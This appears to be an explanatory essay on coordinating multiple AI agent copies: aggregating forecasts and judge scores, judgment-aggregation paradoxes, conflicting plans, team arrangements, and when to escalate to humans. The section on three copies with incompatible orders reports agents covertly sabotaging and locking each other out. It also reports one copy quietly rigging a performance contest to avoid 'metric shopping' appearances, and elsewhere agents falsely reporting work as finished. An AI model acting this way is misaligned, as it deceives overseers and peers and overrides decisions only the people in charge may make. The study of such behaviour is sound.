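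For quantities such as minutes, the main choice is between the mean and the median. Suppose eight copies estimate the lock at 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 240 minutes. The mean is 33.5 minutes, which is far from every estimate, and the median is 4. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, favour the median because one extreme estimate has little effect on it, and because it only requires values that can be ranked. It therefore also works for grades such as A, B and C, which have no average. A copy told to argue for one side can pull the mean towards its view by exaggerating, but it can't do that to the median. Before ignoring the 240, though, the engineer should find out where it came from, since that copy may have noticed that the script has to wait for the nightly backup.

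### What averaging gains

Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity to show where the benefit of averaging comes from:

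error of the mean forecast = average error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean

If the table does lock for more than a minute, the forecasts of 60%, 70% and 95% have an average Brier score of 0.084, while their mean of 75% scores 0.0625. The improvement of about 0.022 equals the variance of the forecasts, and it would be the same if the table didn't lock for that long. If three copies all forecast 70%, averaging doesn't improve the score, however wrong the forecast is.

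Copies of one model often give nearly the same answers. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 5 to forecast which online posts would become popular. On the first night, the forecasts of five identically instructed agents had an average correlation of 0.96. Five agents with different roles and information gave very different reasons, but their forecasts still had a correlation of 0.91. Using different models may not reduce the similarity much either. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), forecasts of football results by seven different models had an average correlation of 0.94.

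Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best team of five forecasts, drawn from a pool of five models, on 113 questions about world events. The winning team had two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but leaving it out hurt accuracy the most because its forecasts were less like the others'. The researchers allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so they never tested a team of five from the same model. They also chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so the advantage of mixing models may be smaller on new questions.

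### Forecasting with parallel runs

The AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten agents on each question. Each one searches the news independently and gives a probability. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compared ways of combining the ten on 498 questions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
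| Mean without the highest and lowest forecasts | 0.1142 |
| Model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Model reads the ten and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor agent that searches for missing facts | 0.1125 |
| Mean, then moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |

Alur and colleagues found that a model that only read the forecasts did worse than the plain mean and gave outlying opinions too much weight. The supervisor agent instead reads the ten lines of reasoning, identifies where they disagree, and searches for evidence to settle those points, such as how often similar events have happened. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.

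Moving the mean away from 50% helped more than the supervisor did. This adjustment multiplies the log odds by √3, about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. Alur and colleagues justify it by the models' tendency to hedge towards 50%, not by independent evidence. Their complete system, with the supervisor, also scored 0.1076, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds after this adjustment. The median forecast of human superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.1110, but the difference could be due to chance.

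Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, later tried a similar supervisor with a forecasting agent run five times per question. In preliminary tests, the supervisor, which read all five runs and could search, did worse than the mean of their forecasts, but Murphy gives no figures for this comparison. Averaging the forecasts helped, and averaging their log odds helped slightly more, though not consistently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the median of five samples also generally beat a single sample.

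In one of Murphy's examples, five runs estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Four rated it likely. The fifth found that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw, and estimated 28%. The mean was 57%, and the site did not make the change. Like a vote, the average gave no extra weight to the fifth run's finding, so the engineer should check the reasons behind an outlying estimate before averaging it with the others.

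It is better to leave failed runs out of the average than to give them a default value. Murphy's system recorded a run that timed out as 50%. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails, that default lowers the mean to 86%, or to 91% when averaging log odds.

Instead of averaging opinions, a system can weigh the evidence piece by piece. Murphy had a model rate how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, then combined the resulting ratios with a prior. Related articles often repeat the same facts, so multiplying the ratios counted those facts more than once. The method worked best when the combined weight was shrunk to 35% or less, but even then it did worse than letting the model judge the probability directly. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also combine likelihoods with an explicit prior, but for most models and measures their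 system did better than asking a model to read all the evidence together. Murphy's comparison had only 80 questions, so it is still unclear whether explicit calculation helps.

### Scores from several judges

An operator may want to combine scores from several judge calls. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with five wordings of the same instructions, such as asking whether a reply was "understandable" or "clear and easy to comprehend". With one fixed wording and almost no random sampling, the scores matched about 90% of the time. Across the five wordings, they matched 32% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 14% on longer scales.

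The researchers then compared four ways of combining the five scores by how well the results correlated with human scores on three datasets:

| Rule | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score given by more than half, otherwise drop the item | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Score given by more than half, otherwise the average | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

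The best rule leaves out every item without a majority. On scales with more than two values, only 58.7% of items had one, so the rule's high correlation comes partly from skipping the hard cases. When Subasic and colleagues used the average for those cases, the result was worse than a plain average on two of the three datasets. Dropping items may be acceptable in a benchmark, but an engineer who needs a score for this migration can't drop it, so the plain average is probably the safer choice. The researchers also didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the gain may come from judging more often.

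An average can hide disagreement among judges. If three judges give the migration script 9 out of 10 and two give it 2, the average of 6.2 makes it look mediocre, when the judges disagree about whether it has a serious fault. The engineer should look at the individual scores as well.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the shop's rule is that a migration may ship if it is both tested and reversible, and not otherwise. Three copies apply the rule:

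| | Tested? | Reversible? | May ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every copy has applied the rule correctly, but the majority answers together break it. By majority vote, the migration meets each condition but still may not ship. Legal scholars first noticed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges.

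List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more that has to judge two separate propositions and their conjunction ("both are true"), along with the negations of all three. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets out four conditions that no rule for combining the judgments can meet together:

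1. **Universal domain.** The rule accepts every possible combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.
2. **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are always complete and consistent.
3. **Systematicity.** The group's answer on each proposition depends only on the individual answers to that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.
4. **Anonymity.** Swapping the members' judgments around makes no difference.

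The three copies show why. Under systematicity and anonymity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many copies support it. "Tested", "reversible" and "not both" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. If the group rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "not tested", "not reversible" and "both", which is also a contradiction.

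A group can escape the paradox by relaxing a condition. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the paradox disappears if, roughly, the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all at one end. Copies that differ only in how strict they are would fit this pattern, but copies 2 and 3, which each reject the condition the other accepts, do not.

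Numbers can conflict in the same way. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total equals the product of the other two figures. The average estimates are €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers, which implies a total of €3,090 billion, but the average of the experts' totals is about €3,016 billion. Medians have the same problem. The simplest remedy is to combine the experts' estimates for each of the first two quantities and calculate total output from the results.

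### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

That remedy is an example of deciding by premises. The group would vote on "tested" and "reversible" and apply the shop's rule to the results, so the migration script would ship. This method gives up systematicity, because votes on the conclusion no longer count. If the group decided by conclusion instead, it would vote only on "may ship", and the script would not ship. That gives up completeness, because the group has a verdict but no collective reasons for it.

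Which method is more accurate depends on the truth. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 80% chance of judging each condition correctly. The chance of the right decision is then:

| Actual state of the migration | By premises | By conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and reversible | 80% | 70% |
| Only one of the two | 91% | 93% |
| Neither | 99% | 99.5% |

Deciding by premises approves more of the migrations that should be approved, but also slightly more of the ones that should be rejected. If a wrong approval could destroy customer data, the engineer may prefer to decide by conclusion. Errors shared by the copies would lower these figures.

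With more conditions, the two methods can diverge further. List and Pettit describe three workers who all reject a proposal, although a majority accepts each of the premises that would justify it. In the migration, the shop might add a third condition, that the billing team is ready:

| | Tested? | Reversible? | Billing ready? | May ship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copy 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
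| Copy 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An aggregator that keeps each claim that most of the three reviews support would report that the migration is tested and reversible and that billing is ready. A reader would conclude that the migration may ship, even though none of the copies believed that.

The merged report may still be right. If copy 1 answered "no" on reversibility only because it never found the backup that the other two had opened, the merged report rests on better information than any single review. If copy 1 tried to restore the backup and failed, the majority is mistaken. The engineer should have each "no" checked before merging, and recheck any merged conclusion that no copy reached.

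### Keeping one copy's whole view

When nobody can check the disputed claims, it can be safer to adopt one copy's complete set of judgments. If that copy is consistent, so is the result. Dietrich and List describe two suitable rules that also treat all the copies equally. One adopts the complete set of judgments that the most copies share. The other chooses the consistent set that differs least, in total, from all the copies' sets.

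In the last example, each copy's view differs from the other two copies' views by a total of four answers. The merged view that approves the migration differs from the three copies' views by a total of six. The three original views therefore tie for closest, but the tie doesn't affect the verdict because all three copies concluded not to ship.

Keeping one copy's whole view makes most sense when its parts depend on one another, as in a diagnosis of why a job failed or an estimate built on a chain of assumptions. Replacing one assumption with the majority's can invalidate everything calculated from it. An aggregator can still merge separate findings, such as those on the billing job and the tax report. A review often contains both linked and separate judgments, so the engineer can keep one copy's argument intact and attach the other copies' unresolved objections to it. The engineer should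 choose that copy by a rule, such as picking the one whose view has the smallest total difference from the others, since always taking the first copy would be no more accurate than running only one.

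## Resolving conflicting plans and actions

A disagreement among reviewers can wait until the engineer decides, but copies that are changing the system may do damage in the meantime. If one copy deletes the old address column tonight while another writes billing code that relies on the column being kept for a month, billing fails even though each copy followed its own plan correctly.

Two sound plans can break each other because each assumes something about what everyone else will do. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example from a service that stores prices in a database. One agent adds a cache of recently read prices so the service doesn't have to look them up again, and makes the existing update function clear a price from the cache whenever it changes. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that changes many prices at once by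 writing directly to the database. Each change works alone, but with both in place, a customer looks up a price of 100, the new function lowers it to 80 without clearing the cache, and the next customer still sees 100. The owner wants both changes, so a vote or a judge can't solve the problem by picking one.

An aggregator can cause the same kind of failure by combining the best steps from several plans. "Delete the column tonight" and "let the billing team switch next month" both sound reasonable, but no copy proposed doing both, and the combination can't work because the billing team needs the column until it switches.

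### The cost of finding out late

When instances produce conflicting plans, discarding one before any instance acts on it wastes little more than the effort of writing it. Once an instance has acted, rejecting its plan means undoing the finished work and whatever other instances have built on it. A deleted database column may be impossible to recover if there is no backup.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared early and late intervention in nine scripted scenarios. One scenario succeeded without coordination, four succeeded with a detector that warned agents about collisions, and all nine succeeded with a planner that scheduled the work beforehand. Git, which developers use to combine their changes, reports a merge conflict when two changes affect the same lines. It reported 13 conflicts without coordination, 12 with the detector and none with the planner.

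The detector did as well as the planner when tasks ran one after another, because its warning arrived in time. When agents worked simultaneously, the warning arrived after the edit and made no difference. However, a planner can only schedule around collisions it can foresee, and outside a scripted test an agent often discovers halfway through a task that it needs another file.

### Six arrangements

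Developers use several arrangements to stop copies from getting in one another's way, and often combine them:

| Arrangement | Conflict it prevents | Conflict it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate workspaces | One copy overwrites a file that another is editing | Both copies run tests on the same database |
| Claims and locks | Two copies do the same task | Two copies do different tasks with incompatible assumptions |
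| One writer | Two copies make competing changes | The writer misunderstands the task |
| A lead who picks a plan | Copies carry out rival plans | A copy departs from the chosen plan |
| Propose, then commit | Copies discover a foreseeable collision after editing | A copy needs an unexpected change or breaks its promise |
| Merge, then test | Changes that fail together reach customers | The tests don't cover the failure |

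A separate workspace gives each copy of the agent its own set of the project's files, but Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, warns that the copies still share databases, test accounts and cloud services. One copy's trial migration could delete the column that another copy's billing test is about to read. Hall recommends separate databases and test data where possible, and otherwise letting only one copy at a time change the shared resource.

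Copies of one model have particular trouble sharing a resource because they tend to make the same move at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon had programs requesting a slot thirty times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Asking more often may help a single agent, but not when every copy does it. A rule set by the operator, such as a fixed turn for each copy, would prevent this competition.

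Claims and locks can organise large projects. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler without a lead agent. A copy claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, and if two copies tried to claim the same task, git forced the second to choose another (InfoQ, 2026). Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the copies produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, and that the compiler could build the Linux kernel.

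A lock on a task doesn't cover the task's effects on other code. Hall therefore suggests assigning ownership of interfaces, the agreed formats for passing data between parts of a program. In the migration, one copy would own the layout of the customer table, and the copies working on billing and the web pages would have to ask before relying on a change. Hall also suggests giving each claim an expected end date, so an abandoned session doesn't block the other copies.

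Only one copy edits, while the others investigate, look for unusual cases and criticise the plan. The eight migration reviews already fit this arrangement. Using one writer is slower than having several copies write at once, but nobody has to reconcile three implementations afterwards.

In propose-then-commit, each copy lists the files, interfaces and shared resources it expects to change, and none starts editing until the lists are compatible. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, found some support for this approach when they gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same project. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that began with a message containing a plan, compared with 51.5% of runs that didn't. But being able to exchange messages didn't significantly increase the share of runs in which both features worked. One pair agreed exactly which lines each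 agent would edit, but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. To be useful, a proposal also has to describe what the code will do.

### When a clean merge fails

Git can report that two changes combine cleanly even when the resulting program doesn't work. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of interference from earlier research on merging. Textual interference occurs when both changes edit the same lines, and it is the only kind git checks for. Syntactic interference produces code that breaks the language's rules, build interference prevents the program from building, and semantic interference produces a program that runs but does the wrong thing, as in the price example.

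Xia and colleagues tested how often agents fail when their information is out of date. They took twelve helper functions from Django, a framework for building websites, and wrote changes that renamed a function, required an extra input or altered what it returned. GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the function without knowing about the change. In 105 of 108 runs, tests passed with either change alone but failed when the two were combined, even though they merged without conflicts. When GPT-5.5 received a short message describing the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded.

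These rates come from tasks that the researchers designed to conflict. They also had agents solve 417 pairs of real Django tasks, taken from changes that people had already reviewed and merged, and found interference in only one of 834 runs. The developers may have removed incompatibilities before merging, so this result doesn't show that parallel work is usually safe. Neither experiment measures how often the unreviewed work of eight copies would conflict.

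At first the researchers found more interference than this, because they tested each change with only its own tests but tested the merged code with both sets. If a change broke the other task's tests by itself, the failure therefore looked like interference between the two changes. An engineer can avoid this mistake by running all the tests on each change separately and then on the combination. The combined run should come before anything reaches the live database, since reversing a merge doesn't restore a deleted column.

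### Two requests for one program

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) compares several arrangements on the same tasks. Each task has two requests that might come from different developers. In some pairs, the requests affect the same code in conflicting ways, but one carefully written version can satisfy both. For example, one developer might want a sorting function to ignore capitalization, while another wants it to sort in descending order. In other pairs, the two pieces of code have to use the same interface.

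A run succeeded only if the final program satisfied both requests. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks, and averages for six combinations of open models and agent software on 155 tasks:

| Arrangement | Claude, same code | Claude, shared interface | Open models, same code | Open models, shared interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
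| One agent that delegates both requests | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two in parallel, told of each other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Two in parallel, free to exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Two in parallel, messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Two in parallel, messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

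Much of the drop from 62% to 16% comes from missing information rather than from the use of two agents. When each parallel agent also received the other's request and an instruction to solve both together, Claude's success rate rose to 56%. This setup used 2.74 times as many price-weighted tokens as one agent, so it was poor value if a single agent could have done the whole job.

Messages alone helped much less, though the agents usually discussed the right subject. Mediratta and colleagues found that about a third of Claude's messages went unread, and that recipients read only 21% to 23% of them before making their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, sometimes because small differences in style, such as the order of import lines, caused a merge conflict, and sometimes because each agent left the merging to its partner.

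Assigning an owner to clashing code seemed to help. When Claude's agents knew both requests, they assigned an owner in 85% of their conversations about such code. Runs in which they did so succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Owners weren't assigned at random, so some of this difference may come from easier tasks.

Working in turn cost about the same as working in parallel, though it takes longer if both agents work at the same speed. Its main weakness was that the second agent sometimes replaced the first one's work, as in 23% of Claude's hand-offs on clashing code. Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the overall rate of replacement, from 15% to 30%. Agents often treated an edit with another agent's name on it as a failed attempt at their own task, whereas without the history they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.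 A hand-off should therefore explain what the earlier change is for.

The researchers selected tasks that require coordination, so the gaps don't show how often ordinary parallel work goes wrong. They also counted a parallel run as a success if any of three ways of merging worked, including one that used a model to resolve conflicts. With git alone, the success rate on clashing code for two agents unaware of each other would have dropped from 16% to 14% for Claude, and from 19% to 9% on average for the open models.

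### How Claude Code's teams coordinate

Anthropic's agent teams for Claude Code combine several of these arrangements. The lead creates a shared task list, and teammates claim tasks from it. The software locks a file during each claim so that two teammates can't take the same task, and teammates can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. If the lead records that deleting the column depends on updating the billing job, no teammate can claim the deletion before the update is complete. But teammates sometimes fail to mark a finished task as complete, which blocks the tasks that depend on it.

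For risky work, a user can have teammates plan before they edit. Each teammate can only read files while it plans, then sends the lead an approval request. Claude Code approves the request automatically when it arrives, without the lead reviewing the plan. If one teammate planned to delete a column tonight and another planned to keep it for a month, Claude Code would approve both plans.

The teammates' edits and commands go through the usual permission checks, and any prompts appear in the lead's session for the user to answer. A teammate can't consent on the user's behalf. If the user started the lead with permission checks turned off, they are off for every teammate too. Each prompt covers only one action, so a user could approve two actions that each seem sensible without noticing that they conflict.

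The task lock doesn't stop two teammates from editing the same file. Anthropic warns that this leads to overwriting and advises giving each teammate different files. An engineer who wants the plans compared could ask ordinary subagents for plans only, because they return their results to the main agent. The main agent or the engineer could then choose one plan before creating any tasks. Claude Code can also run a script whenever a teammate tries to mark a task complete, and the script can block completion if, for instance, the billing tests fail on the combined code.

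### Large teams on one program

In August 2026, Anthropic reported how teams of 10 to 80 agents coordinated while building a text-based fantasy game over twelve hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes) that each team merged. It also measured code sharing, roughly how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

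Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 coordinated worst, and their merge rates fell steeply as the teams grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but closed few of them. The proposed changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

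A high merge rate can therefore mean that the agents avoided one another. Avoidance works when the parts of a project are independent, but the migration script, the billing job and the shop's web pages all depend on the same table. Merging also didn't make the games good, since they were all hard to understand and didn't run at a speed suited to human players.

Anthropic tried three prompts. One told the agents to form their own teams, another gave them specific kinds of team to form, and the third made one agent the chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference. Since the title alone did little, an operator who wants a lead to prevent conflicts probably needs software that stops other copies from starting work until the lead has decided.

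### Recurring causes of failure

A team can fail because its members can't do the work or because their work doesn't fit together, and the two problems need different remedies. Mediratta and colleagues read Claude's failed runs to tell the two problems apart. When one agent handled both requests, 92% of its failures came from code that didn't do what the tests required. When two agents worked in parallel on clashing code, better coding by each agent would not have fixed 58% of the failures, because both halves passed their own tests but no way of combining them worked.

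Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, offer a broader classification with 14 types of failure in three categories. The examples here apply the categories to the migration:

| Category | Possible example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| System design | No copy has responsibility for the billing job | Change the roles or instructions |
| Misalignment between agents | One copy knows about the billing job but doesn't tell the copy writing the script | Share the fact before work begins |
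| Task verification | The team declares success after checking only that the script runs | Test the billing job as well |

The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* draws its failure categories from 150 records of runs. Annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A model then helped label more than 1,600 records from seven systems. These systems used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the failure types may occur in different proportions in newer systems, but the categories are still a useful checklist.

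Khatua and colleagues studied misalignment more closely by reading 50 failed runs from their experiment. They attributed 42% to agents that ignored what their partner had clearly said it was doing, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't have known because it had no access to that workspace. A promise is safer if it comes with something the other copy can inspect, such as the code or a test that both can run.

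More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in groups with instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the necessary skill, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had the skill but didn't cooperate.

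### One agent or a team

Mediratta and colleagues' results support giving the whole job to one agent when it can hold all the relevant information. Khatua and colleagues found the same with older models. When two agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 split a pair of features between them, they completed both in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

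A fair comparison also has to control what the agents know. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers can't credit a difference to coordination unless each arrangement has access to the same information. By that standard, the 62% and 16% in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment don't isolate the effect of adding an agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* lets each arrangement use as much computing power as its design requires, while other researchers keep the total fixed.

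In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same and changed only how the agents were arranged. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table shows how two kinds of team compared with one agent. The changes are relative, so a rise from 40% to 50% would appear as +25%.

| Test | One agent | Separate agents, results joined | Agents directed by a lead |
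|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

Financial analysis suited a team because agents could study news, company filings and operations separately before the lead combined their findings. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks, which required a short sequence of steps, such as finding a recipe, moving the materials and making the object. Teams used part of their budget to assign and discuss steps that one agent could carry out alone.

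The system joined the separate agents' outputs without comparing their answers, so their poor results are weak evidence about voting. The software and command-line tests also had only 20 tasks per combination, so chance could have substantially affected the results.

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they report that the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help or harm in 94% of cases on the software and command-line tests. They call it a practical rule, not a universal law. On the office tasks, for example, a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, yet a team that discussed the work without a lead did about 6% better. An operator with spare computing power might also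 benefit from a team that does worse than a single agent under a fixed budget.

Teams can also search more widely when the agents don't depend on one another's work. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, described earlier, the 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating agents could look anywhere, while the others had to focus on particular directories. Within those directories, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so together they found more than either did alone.

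In the migration, several copies can search different parts of the code for uses of the old column, because one copy's search doesn't affect another's. Updating the billing job, moving the data and deleting the column have to happen in order, so one copy should probably do all three. For Claude Code, Anthropic similarly recommends a single session or subagents over a team for sequential work, edits to the same file or tasks with many dependencies.

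### Three copies with incompatible orders

Giving one agent all the information doesn't help if its orders contradict one another. Anthropic created such a conflict by telling three copies of a model to translate the same Python program, running on a shared machine, each into a different language (Rust, TypeScript and Go in the published examples). The copies didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and watched each group for four hours.

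With every model Anthropic tested, copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's work, sometimes covertly, and tried to shut one another out of the machine. Anthropic classified each run by how it ended: all three copies agreed on a resolution (a truce), one copy won by force, all but one gave up, or the conflict never ended.

| Model | Outcome |
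|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or remained unsettled, with dozens still unresolved after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Most runs ended within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most runs ended within two hours, some by force at first and then by truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% of runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one copy had first won by force |

In many of the successful runs, the copies recognised that their instructions conflicted, removed the harmful code they had added and asked a person to intervene. However, Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the other copies out before settling the conflict productively. On a real system, customers could have lost service in the meantime.

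Some truces also settled a question the copies had no authority to decide. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest over which version of the program performed best. The copy responsible for the Rust version proposed an objective test while noting in its reasoning that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others and reminded itself in a note to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two copies gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

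When the copies agreed to judge the languages on performance, they decided what mattered to the company. The contest may have measured speed accurately, but a company might prefer TypeScript because its programmers already know it, or Go because its other services use it.

### Conflicts that only the people in charge can settle

The engineer can check whether one final result would satisfy every instruction. If so, the copies can settle the conflict themselves. For example, a sorting function can ignore capitalization and sort in descending order, so two copies given those instructions only need to agree on the code. But if three copies are each told to replace the same Python program with a single backend, one entirely in Rust, one in TypeScript and one in Go, somebody has to withdraw or change an instruction.

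If one person gave all the conflicting orders, that person can clarify them. If the orders came from different people, those people have to agree, or someone with authority over all of them has to choose. Having the copies vote doesn't help, because a majority of copies has no more authority than one copy.

The same applies to less obvious conflicts over priorities. Suppose the database team has ordered the old column deleted tonight to meet a deadline, while the billing team has asked for a month to update its job. The copies can work out how long both columns could coexist, what that would cost and which invoices would fail without the old one. They may find a solution that satisfies both teams, such as deleting the column tonight but giving the billing job a temporary read-only table. If they can't, the two teams or their manager must decide whether to miss the deadline or interrupt billing.

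While the copies wait, they should stop changing the disputed part of the system, leave it in a working state, and preserve both original requests. Hall warns that asking agents to reconcile each other's changes often produces a third version that nobody intended. A short account of what each team wanted, and why one result can't satisfy both, gives the people responsible a clearer choice than two half-merged scripts.

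## Deciding when to act and when to ask a person

Suppose the billing team has updated its nightly job, and the engineer has eight fresh copies review the migration again. Seven now recommend shipping it. The eighth objects that a tax report that runs only in January also reads the old address column. The engineer can run the script, run more copies, gather more evidence, leave the database alone or ask someone who knows about the tax report.

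An agent abstains when it leaves the database alone and escalates when it passes the decision on. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, distinguishes an explicit abstention from silence, a timeout or a failure. Without this distinction, a system might count a crashed copy as having no objection.

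Running more copies is easy, but their votes reinforce any mistake the model usually makes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on items it usually got wrong fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five. Gathering more evidence is usually more useful than adding votes, provided it costs less than a person's time.

### The cost rule

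If a reviewer would catch every error, a review pays when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of review

Suppose past decisions with a seven-to-one split were wrong 6% of the time, and a review costs 20. If a mistake costs 500, acting without review loses 30 on average, so the engineer should ask. If a mistake costs 200, the average loss is 12, so the engineer should act. The two options break even when a mistake costs about 333.

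DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, express the same rule as a threshold. An agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of review / cost of an error)

which is 96% for the mistake that costs 500 and 90% for the one that costs 200. The copies' record of 94% falls between the two.

The engineer can also make a review unnecessary by reducing the cost or the chance of a mistake. Keeping the old column for a month might cut the cost of a mistake from 500 to 200, which lowers the expected cost to 0.06 × 200 = 12, less than the 20 for a review. Or suppose a trial on a duplicate database costs 5, exposes 80% of mistakes and never rejects a sound migration. The chance of shipping a mistake falls from 6% to 1.2%, so the expected cost is 5 + 0.012 × 500 = 11. This is also less than the cost of a review, and a migration that passes the trial is safe enough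 to ship without one.

Real reviewers miss errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day. When the system asked them about every action, they approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. A reviewer who catches only about 60% of errors saves 0.06 × 500 × 0.6 = 18 on average, so a review that costs 20 is no longer worthwhile. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A database engineer may do better on a migration, but the operator should measure that.

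*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for the reviewer's own mistakes. Its threshold, when no further work remains, is

reviewer's chance of being right − (cost of review / cost of an error)

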